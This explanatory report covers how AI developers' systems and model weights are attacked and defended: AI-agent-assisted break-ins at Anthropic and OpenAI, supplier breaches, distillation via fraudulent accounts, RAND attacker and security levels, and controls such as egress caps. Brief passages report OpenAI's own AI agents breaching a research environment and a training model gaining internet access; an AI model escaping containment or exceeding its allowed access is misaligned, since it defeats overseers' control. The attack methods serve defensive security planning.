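Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, a short-lived body set up to cut federal spending, founded Cathedral Systems in 2026. In early October the start-up told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report based on Cathedral's own draft account. Cathedral said its AI agents had exploited flaws in third-party business software that Anthropic uses, and had found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours. The business magazine Inc. Russia, summarising the same report, says some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models.

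Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said these systems held contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts, and that the researchers had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. The press accounts quote no denial from Anthropic about the Slack messages. The main uncertainty is what those messages contained, since they could be more valuable to a competitor than anything else the researchers took.

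The companies also disagree about how long the work took. Logan Graham, a security lead at Anthropic, said it took "several days", according to *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026). Both figures could be right, because Anthropic says the researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into its software directly. Cathedral may have counted only the time after its agents turned to the suppliers' software.

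Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off the access the same day, according to a statement in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and says it has seen no sign that anyone else used the flaws. Infobae objects that detection did not prevent the intrusion, since the agents had already found salaries and transcripts. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings for the Post. He considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed outside software much better.

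Cathedral submitted its report through Anthropic's programme for paying outsiders who find flaws. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, researchers should go no further than necessary to prove that a flaw exists, and should avoid reading communications. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of hiding the full extent of its activity and exaggerating the risk to national security, while Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Graham also called the method "out of scope" because it relied on flaws in several suppliers' products. A hired attacker would ignore the programme's limits, though they may affect whether Cathedral deserves a reward.

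Both security firms gain from publicity about break-ins. Cathedral sells its services to the US government, and investors have valued it at $1.4 billion. A week after the Post's report, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's defences. Hacktron sells a security product on the same website where it posts about flaws it has found in other companies' software. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed that the intrusions happened, but claims about speed or national danger deserve more scepticism because they are also good advertising for the firms. Anthropic, by contrast, is preparing to sell shares and would prefer investors to think the breach was minor.

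### Break-ins through suppliers

Hacktron and Cathedral both used flaws in a supplier's product to reach the developer's systems. An attacker can also stop at the supplier's systems if they already hold what he wants. Anthropic did not intend Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for public use, and gave access to a small group of companies, including Apple and Goldman Sachs. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* relays reports that a private online group had been using the model since its launch through a system linked to a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the supplier's environment.

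The group could send requests to Mythos, but no report says that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the misuse by cutting off the group's access. Even temporary use of such a model might help a hired hacker find flaws in someone else's software.

Knowledge from an earlier data breach helped the group get in, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. No link has been confirmed to the breach reported in 2026 at Mercor, a contractor that supplies AI developers with training data. Such a contractor would be a useful target in any case, because attackers can learn from the tasks a developer orders which abilities it is trying to improve.

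Some suppliers hold only customer records. According to a repost of OpenAI's notice to customers, *Open AI Third-party security incident*, the breach at Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website, involved names, email addresses and technical account data. The notice warned customers to expect phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or other information. An intruder could use the data to choose victims and make the emails more believable. Phishing also threatens developers' staff, and OpenAI has said that one campaign targeted its employees.

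Developers and their contractors also leak information by accident, and a sponsor might get it without paying anyone to break in. In January 2024, a contractor mistakenly sent an outsider a file with the names of Anthropic customers and what they owed, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it suffered a data leak*. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reported that Congressman Josh Gottheimer had asked Anthropic to explain recent leaks of its source code.

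A developer can limit the damage from a flaw in a supplier's product by giving each supplier access to very little, even if it can't make the product secure. A flaw in sales software exposes whatever that software can reach, which at Anthropic apparently did not include the model weights. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told TechRadar that a company's security can be no better than that of its weakest supplier, but this is too strong for a developer that separates its systems well.

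### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Many developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but they generally forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Anyone who does so anyway has to hide who they are and how many answers they are collecting.

An attacker can copy a model without standing out by spreading his questions across many accounts. Anthropic's figures from February 2026 were more than 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so any single account could pass for an ordinary customer's. Resellers make the copying still harder to detect. They open many accounts and sell access to other people, so the developer sees the reseller's accounts, with the copier's questions mixed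 in among those of customers who only want help with their work. Anthropic therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or many similar questions.

The copier gets only text, and his own model learns different weights from it. He still needs computing power, engineers and a capable model to start with, and his copy may be poor at anything his questions did not cover. Someone who steals the weights has the original model with all its abilities.

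Like the intermediaries in hacking cases, a reseller hides the buyer's name from the victim. But it sells access to a product, so nobody has to break into a private system. If Anthropic's accusation is correct, its figures are evidence that companies will use deception to learn from a rival's model. The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses.

### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights

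The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights up to December 2025, and none of the incidents made public in 2026 changes that. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach its weights, and OpenAI says the code store that Hacktron entered does not contain them. The group that used Mythos had access to a running model rather than its weights.

These cases are only modest evidence that the weights are safe. Hacktron's researchers stopped soon after they reached the code store, so nobody learned whether they could have gone further. The assurances also come from the developers, which know their systems best but benefit from appearing secure.

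Weights have leaked without a known break-in. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA on a public forum. Meta had been sharing the model with many approved researchers outside the company. The leak was a failure to control authorised copies, so it is weak evidence of how well a developer can guard weights that it keeps to itself. But it does show that a developer can quickly lose control of a model once one recipient decides to publish it.

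### Whether a company has hired criminals against an AI developer

No public case up to December 2026 shows anyone hiring criminals to attack an AI developer. The people who entered OpenAI in July and Anthropic in October have given their names, and no report identifies a client behind either break-in. Wright reports nothing to suggest that OpenAI had any part in the Anthropic break-in, although OpenAI hired Cathedral, the firm responsible, soon afterwards. OpenAI announced that agreement openly, and it concerns OpenAI's own defences.

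A competitor can also learn a developer's methods with less risk by hiring its engineers for what they know. Some engineers have allegedly brought confidential files as well. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over such claims about poached employees, and Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint.

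Developers take the possibility of paid spying seriously. The same report says that OpenAI warns staff in training sessions that competitors or state-backed outsiders might offer them money for information, and that Anthropic and Google employees have received similar warnings. In one OpenAI training scenario, a spy takes a child to a playground to befriend an employee who is there with their own child. These scenarios show what OpenAI fears, but they aren't evidence that such attempts have happened.

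The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that no hired attack has happened, because hired attackers are unlikely to appear in the public record. Hacktron and Cathedral wanted people to know what they had done, but a hacker with a client has good reason to keep quiet, and a developer may not want to publicise its failure. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion more than a year after OpenAI did, and of Hacktron's entry almost two months after OpenAI did. Even when an intrusion becomes public, people may still learn nothing about a sponsor, as in the 2023 case.

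None of this shows how many attacks remain hidden. Randy Watt, whose company sells threat assessments, told the Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but the article gives no evidence for that ratio.

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against some crimes than others. If a gang had sold a frontier model's weights to many buyers, a copy would probably have appeared in public by now, as happened with LLaMA. A single buyer who kept the weights on their own machines would be much harder to notice, and a competitor who paid for one research memo could use it for years without anyone outside the company finding out.

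## Choosing which attackers to plan for

An AI developer has to decide how strong an attacker it intends to stop. Trying to stop every conceivable attacker would leave little time for research, but a developer that planned only for amateurs could lose its model weights to a competent gang. RAND's 2024 report on model weights provided a scale for making this decision, and developers, officials and journalists now often use it.

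### Five classes of attacker

RAND ranks attacking operations by the people, time, money and skill behind them. It calls the five ranks operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5. The table follows the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Class | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
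| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own tools, but no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access, or an insider's access with far fewer resources | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
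| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

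Each budget covers a single operation. According to the same definitions, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

To estimate which attacks each class of attacker could carry out, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class was to succeed with each of 38 methods. RAND then showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate the results. Some experts gave only ranges or comments, so the published scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average.

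In an example from a RAND press release (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the victim's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance.

These scores apply to attacks on an average technology company with basic defences, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker usefully closer to the weights. Attacks on a well-defended developer should therefore succeed less often. But each score is for a single operation, and a sponsor can pay for several. If every attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, five attempts would give about a 67 per cent chance of at least one success.

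The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and more about hacking than about bribery, extortion or physical break-ins. RAND's scores are therefore most reliable for criminals who attack over a network, and less reliable for those who bribe employees.

The attacker's class matters less for algorithmic insights. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, former employees or badly configured systems. These attacks succeed because the defender made a mistake, so the attacker needs little money or skill.

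### Five levels of protection

RAND matches each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop OC3 attackers. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that someone could plausibly claim that such a system stops most OC5 operations.

At SL1 a developer relies on standard commercial security products, and at SL2 it applies industry best practices without leaving gaps. SL2 does not cover insiders, so a developer that stops there has no adequate plan for an employee who takes a bribe. At SL3 the developer assumes that an attacker may already be inside, and sharply limits who can reach the weights and how. SL4 enforces the most important limits in hardware. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at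 SL5.

RAND built the levels from the experts' scores. If a class of attackers received more than the lowest score for a method of attack, RAND added the measures against that method to the level for that class. It then adjusted the lists of measures with the experts' help. RAND describes the lists as benchmarks that should inform a security team's decisions, not as a standard that companies must meet.

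RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, lists 262 controls against 31 of the more feasible methods of attack and says a developer could put them in place within six to twelve months. SL5, by contrast, was a level RAND considered impossible to achieve with the technology available in 2024.

A developer can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the levels to algorithmic insights, suggest that a company might reasonably aim to protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at only the second if it thought attackers were more likely to want the weights. The opposite choice might make more sense for a developer worried about a competitor's spies.

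### Where hired criminals fall

Most hired hackers belong in OC2 or OC3. Daniel Kaye, who attacked the Liberian phone company Lonestar, appears to have worked alone like an OC2 attacker, but a fee of up to $10,000 a month for more than a year would have put him well over the OC2 budget. Aviram Azari's business as a whole looks like OC3, because he paid several groups of hackers over nearly five years. But he had thousands of victims, so even if he had spent all of his clients' $4.8 million on hacking, that would have been at most a few thousand dollars per victim. Each victim therefore faced something closer to OC2.

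A rich sponsor can raise an OC2 hacker to OC3 fairly directly by paying for ten people instead of one, keeping them on the job for months, and buying tools they would otherwise have to make. Getting from OC3 to OC4 is harder. Many wealthy people could afford OC4's $10 million, but OC4 attackers are also assumed to have state resources, such as protection from arrest and the power to intercept communications. A private sponsor with $10 million would probably get a very well-funded OC3 gang. A government that hired the same gang could supply those resources, as China's ministries allegedly did when they gave the contractor i-Soon steady work and little reason to fear the police.

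A sponsor can also combine attackers whom RAND lists separately. Under RAND's definition, criminal hackers in OC3 have no inside access, and insiders have far less money and skill than the hackers do. A sponsor who hires a gang and bribes an engineer gets the gang's money and skill along with the engineer's access. SL3 includes measures against each of them, but it requires only two independent layers of defence, and the engineer might be able to get the gang past one.

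AI may also be shifting the boundaries between OC levels. Hacktron's AI-assisted break-in at OpenAI would count as OC2 by the time and money it took, although it might have been harder for a criminal, who would have to hide afterwards. But RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. A developer that seems to face OC2 hackers would be wise to plan for OC3, since it can't see who is paying them.

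RAND designed the scale for the theft of weights, so it is a poor guide to violence. Personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material first appears in the benchmark for SL5. Yet Johannes Natland agreed to kill someone in England for €25,000, far less than even OC3's budget. A developer should therefore decide how to protect its people separately from how to protect its weights.

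### The sponsor's calculation

The classes describe what an attacker can do, but a commercial sponsor also considers whether the attack is worth paying for. The sponsor's expected gain is the chance of success times the value of what would be stolen, minus the price of the attack, minus the chance of exposure times the loss it would cause.

Suppose that a theft would be worth $200 million to a competitor, that hiring the attackers costs $2 million, and that they succeed 5 per cent of the time. There is also a 10 per cent chance that someone traces the attack to the competitor, which would cost him $50 million in fines, damages and lost business. All of these numbers are assumptions. In millions of dollars, his expected gain is:

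0.05 × 200 − 2 − 0.10 × 50 = 10 − 2 − 5 = 3

The attack will probably fail, but it is still a good bet. The next table shows how the result changes.

| Situation | Chance of success | Chance of exposure | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 10% | $3 million |
| The developer makes theft harder | 2% | 10% | −$3 million |
| Investigators trace sponsors more often | 5% | 20% | −$2 million |
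| The sponsor feels almost safe from exposure | 5% | 1% | $7.5 million |
| Theft is harder, but the sponsor still feels safe | 2% | 1% | $1.5 million |

In this example the developer doesn't need a perfect defence, because the theft stops being profitable for the competitor once the chance of success falls below 3.5 per cent or the chance of exposure rises above 16 per cent. Each percentage point off the chance of success lowers his expected profit by $2 million, four times the $500,000 effect of adding a point to the chance of exposure. However, making the theft harder may also be more expensive for the developer than making exposure more likely.

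The last two rows are closer to past cases, in which courts convicted hackers and intermediaries but not sponsors. A sponsor who knows this may put his risk of exposure near 1 per cent. Cutting his chance of success to 2 per cent would then no longer deter him, and the developer would have to cut it below 1.25 per cent. Better evidence against sponsors, such as records linking a hacker to his client, therefore makes every other defence more effective.

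The sponsor acts on his own estimates, which may be wrong. An overconfident sponsor may pay for an attack that is bound to lose him money, and the developer still has to deal with the intrusion. Secret defences may stop an attack, but they won't discourage anyone from ordering it.

The calculation works badly for states. A government that valued the weights at $10 billion, perhaps for military reasons, would have the same expected gain of $3 million with only a 0.1 per cent chance of success. It may also spend less on each attack, because it can reuse its tools. Exposure does it little harm if its officers stay at home and its diplomats deny involvement. Iran's repeated plots against Masih Alinejad suggest that arresting the hired attackers does little to deter such a government.

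Making attacks unprofitable also fails against ideological attackers. Someone who believes that a developer endangers humanity isn't trying to make a profit, and may welcome exposure because a trial would publicize their cause. Raising the chance of arrest may not deter them. Against such people, and against states, a developer has to work out what they can do and make that harder, whether or not the attack would be profitable. Nuclear regulators do this with a design basis threat, a written description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat.

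### What developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. Some of these policies are clearer than others about which attackers the security should stop.

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which attackers it does not plan for. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025, it promised to protect its most capable models against criminal gangs, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded states that target the company specifically and a few private groups with the resources of a state. In May 2025 it also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but in a risk report in August 2026 it acknowledged that its security was still not sufficient against sophisticated insiders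 or advanced government-backed hackers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). It added that no leading developer had reached the required level.

The gap around insiders matters more for hired attacks than the gap around states. If a sponsor bribes an engineer who has access to the weights, that engineer is a sophisticated insider by Anthropic's definition, even if the sponsor could never afford an OC4 operation.

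Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers directly to RAND's levels. The 2025 versions recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. They did not recommend SL5 for any model. SL2 would not reliably stop a hired gang or a bribed employee, though Google may well protect its models better than its framework recommends.

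The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger security once a model's abilities reached a threshold called "High", and stronger still at "Critical". It described the kinds of controls OpenAI expected to use but did not promise to stop any particular one of RAND's five classes of attacker, so an outsider can't easily tell which attackers it excludes. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI responded to the press reports of December 2026 by saying that it gives the security of its models high priority and protects them with several overlapping safeguards, some of which use AI.

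Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores cover much more than security, and measure what companies promise rather than what they do, but the weaknesses found include two that also affect security. Many policies qualify important steps with phrases such as "as appropriate", and several measure a company's risk relative to its competitors', so the companies could all lower their standards together without breaking a promise.

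How well the companies protect their weights is harder to establish. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) gave what she called an informal estimate that most leading developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching a solid SL3. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that prepares standards for the highest level. The December 2026 reports put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If both assessments are right, neither company had clearly completed SL3, the level meant to protect against organised criminals, by the end of 2026. Free Press Journal reported that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

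### What the law demands

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the article doesn't define "adequate".

A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that the Code requires extensive cybersecurity measures. Each signatory must state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders, such as a bribed employee, and outsiders who don't work for a state, such as a hired gang. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its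 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it needs people who can judge a developer's defences, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise this oversight requires.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing the most serious risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, so a competitor's quiet theft would probably never qualify.

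The US federal government has concentrated on who can use powerful models. An order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The scheme is voluntary and covers models based on their hacking ability, regardless of how well their developers guard them. The Commerce Department has also reportedly told Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, an opinion column, called this unworkable because Anthropic employs many non-US citizens. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable 5.

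None of these measures requires a developer to reach a particular RAND level. The European and Californian rules mainly require a company to choose which attackers to plan for, describe its defences, and then do what it said it would. RAND has studied stricter arrangements in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries as possible models for AI.

### Whether to aim for SL5

SL5 is far more than a developer needs against criminals. The argument for it concerns the most capable states and is mostly about timing.

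In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on a developer whose models can do nearly all of its research. By then, they argue, much of a model's value would come from the work it does inside the company, and other states would have strong reasons to steal it or to stop a rival from having it. Secure buildings and suitable chips take years to plan, so a developer that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late.

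Arnold (2025) similarly argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months, and that the United States should treat the leading developers as strategic national assets. Thiergart adds that China would still have a motive to attack after catching up, because two countries with equally good models would each have a reason to sabotage the other's. A developer that lost even a few weeks at the wrong moment might never recover its position.

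In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national "sprint" towards SL5 and expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. The second point bears most directly on hired criminals. If a gang can use AI to do work that once required an intelligence agency, SL3 may not stop it for long. Hacktron's quick entry into OpenAI offers some support for this, but three researchers breaking into one company falls far short of an OC4 operation.

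The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*. The draft deals mainly with work that has to start years ahead, and adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. It would put research and internal use of the most capable models on a network with no outside connection, and keep the weights in more restricted areas within that network. The draft lists security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors, but not as endorsers.

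The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This is a more modest goal than running every model at SL5 now, but it would still commit companies to expensive buildings and hardware they might never need.

Many of the objections concern speed. Under the draft, each store of weights would have to stay in one building, and large transfers between buildings would have to use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make training a model across several sites infeasible. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the strict separation of information usual in US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, that government security clearances were too slow, and that developers depended on foreign staff whom they couldn't replace. She concluded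 that the industry needs new methods, but a sceptic could use the same facts to argue against SL5.

Revenue is another problem, because developers earn money by letting customers reach their models over the internet. In 2024, RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model at SL5. If only one company reached SL5, it might lose customers to less careful competitors.

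Opponents of regulation add that companies already have good reasons to protect their models. According to Arnold, they want the United States to let its developers innovate quickly and to use export controls to slow China down. But a developer suffers only part of the harm from a theft. If someone uses a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. *AI Security Priorities* therefore proposes public money for measures that companies can't justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from some of the recommendations.

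Strict security would hinder open research in less obvious ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting insights at the two highest security levels would mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to, which would make it harder to publish, collaborate and recruit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, wants independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems, ProtoThema reported. An isolated network would make the evaluators' work harder, but each outsider with access is one more person a sponsor could bribe. Some Chinese companies release their model weights for free. If free models stay close behind the best American ones, SL5 protects a lead of perhaps a few months, and the two sides disagree about how much those months matter.

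It isn't clear that SL5 is necessary or that it would work. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought its SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, most of the extra money spent on SL5 would be wasted. The Task Force is unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against the strongest states.

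Both sides could agree on SL3 as a minimum. RAND advises companies to complete one level before spending heavily on the next, and to start early only on those parts of the higher levels that take years. A developer that finished SL3 would have defences meant to stop hired gangs and bribed employees, and it would have lost little if it later aimed for a higher level.

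## Protecting model weights

A gang that can't get past a developer's login system may bribe someone who can, so a strong defence in one place doesn't make up for a weak one elsewhere. RAND sorts 38 methods of stealing weights into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the developer's machines, using stolen credentials, breaking the access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI software, eavesdropping on equipment and networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people.

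A developer should build its defences in a roughly fixed order, because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, a cap on outgoing data is useless if another copy of the weights is on a machine without a cap.

### Finding and removing copies

A developer may have many more copies of a model than it needs. Training software saves the weights at intervals so that a failed run can resume. Researchers copy a model to train it further, engineers make smaller versions that are cheaper to run, and serving customers requires copies in several data centres. Other organisations may run copies on their own machines. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, although she expected developers to scale this back.

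The security team starts by listing every copy of the weights, with its location, owner and deletion date. It then deletes the copies nobody needs and bans storing weights on laptops. An attacker who would have targeted the least guarded copy now has to get past the developer's best defences. Researchers lose some convenience, because they can't keep every old version to compare with new ones.

The list of copies goes out of date as soon as someone makes a copy without recording it, and a deleted file can survive in a backup. Regular searches of the company's storage should find such copies, and any unlisted copy is a sign that staff are getting around the rules. The searches have to check files' contents as well as their size, since a compressed or partial copy may be small.

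### Keeping the rest in a few hardened systems

The remaining copies should be kept on dedicated servers with little other software and few network connections. A hacker who gets into sales software or staff messages, as Cathedral says it did at Anthropic, then has no direct route to the weights. Staff members' own computers should have no direct route either. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a password storage company, where a break-in started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

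The servers should store the weights encrypted, with the keys in a separate system, so that someone who steals a disk can't read the weights. A hacker who controls a server with permission to decrypt the weights can still read them, so the developer needs to give few servers that permission.

Engineers can't install whatever tools they like on these systems, and moving existing work onto them is slow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" after the company isolated its research systems more strictly that summer. In mid-August, many of its research jobs were still on hold because engineers had not moved them to the stricter environment. OpenAI made these changes to contain its own AI agents after the Hugging Face attack, but human intruders would face many of the same barriers.

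Exceptions often weaken hardened systems. An engineer may open a connection to fix an urgent fault and forget to close it, or keep access after moving to another team. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses AI models to search for excessive permissions and unintended connections between its systems. Security staff should also investigate any login to a weight server from an unfamiliar machine, and any server whose software no longer matches the approved version.

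### Letting staff use a model without reading its weights

Most researchers need a model's answers but do not need to copy its weights. The developer can therefore give them an interface through which they send requests to a program on the protected server, which runs the model and returns only the result. Further training can work the same way. The researcher sends in data and gets access to the changed model. RAND advises that programs with access to the weights offer only simple functions and contain as little outside code as possible, because each addition may introduce a flaw that an attacker can use.

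Such an interface stops a bribed researcher, or a hacker who has stolen her password, from downloading the model directly. Either could still ask it many questions and train another model on the answers, so RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many answers one set of credentials can obtain.

Limiting researchers to an interface most affects those who study a model's internal workings or try to make it run faster, since they need far more than its answers. Each new kind of experiment may require a new function in the interface. If adding one takes weeks, researchers will press for direct access to the weights, and exceptions may soon become the norm. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should keep direct access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A better interface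 would ease the disagreement, because fewer people would need an exception.

The interface can also become a weak point. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, three people familiar with OpenAI said that employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments where they test models, and that the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly. A defender should look for unreviewed interface changes, a rise in requests for direct access, and accounts that receive far more data than ordinary answers would contain.

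### Requiring a second person

Two-person authorisation requires a second person to approve any sensitive action. It should cover copying weights out of storage, as well as granting access, changing the interface, raising the limit on outgoing data and switching off the logs. Otherwise an insider acting alone could change the rules and then copy the weights without breaking any of them. The software has to refuse the action until the second person approves it, because a written policy won't stop someone who has taken a bribe.

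A sponsor now has to corrupt two employees, either of whom might report him. If he had a 5 per cent chance of corrupting each, and their decisions were independent, he would have a 0.25 per cent chance of corrupting both. The real figure is probably higher, because he can choose two employees who are friends, or bribe one who then deceives the other.

Approval requirements burden researchers mostly by making them wait, especially at night or when few colleagues understand the request well enough to judge it. The most likely failure is that people start approving requests without reading them to avoid delays. This will appear in the logs as approvals within seconds, or as the same two people always approving each other's requests. Developers usually need an emergency procedure for urgent repairs, and frequent use of it is another bad sign.

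A hacker can defeat the rule by taking over both people's accounts. Hardware security keys, small devices that staff must have with them to log in, make this much harder because a fake login page can't copy them.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It works because a model's weights are enormous, while most of its answers are short. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, if each number uses 16 bits. Dividing the number of bits by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief needs to steal them.

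| Speed | Full copy | Copy compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours |

At the lower speed, a thief who starts at six on Friday evening will have sent about a seventh of the full model by Monday morning. If he compresses the model first, he will finish sending it late on Saturday evening, so the cap is only useful if someone is watching over the weekend.

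A developer can choose its cap based on how long it might need to notice and stop a transfer. If that could take three days, the cap has to be about 3.8 megabits per second or less to keep a thief from finishing the compressed copy. The cap must also apply to the combined traffic on all routes out of the network, because ten connections at 10 megabits per second carry as much as one at 100.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others expected them to be ineffective and to do severe damage. Who is right must depend partly on the system. A cluster of machines used only for research may send out little besides results and logs, so a low cap makes researchers wait somewhat longer when they need to move a large file. A public service has to send much more. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*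 (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That comes to about 280 megabits per second, enough to carry the full 2 terabytes of weights in 16 hours if a thief could use all of it. But a thief probably wouldn't control every server, and the developer can cap each one at its share of the traffic.

An intruder who controls the server can remove the cap if it is only a software setting there, so under RAND's SL4 benchmark, hardware enforces it. The cap can also miss a route that nobody thought to block. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training got limited internet access because of a mistake in the settings for DNS, which looks up internet addresses, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese news site IT之家. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

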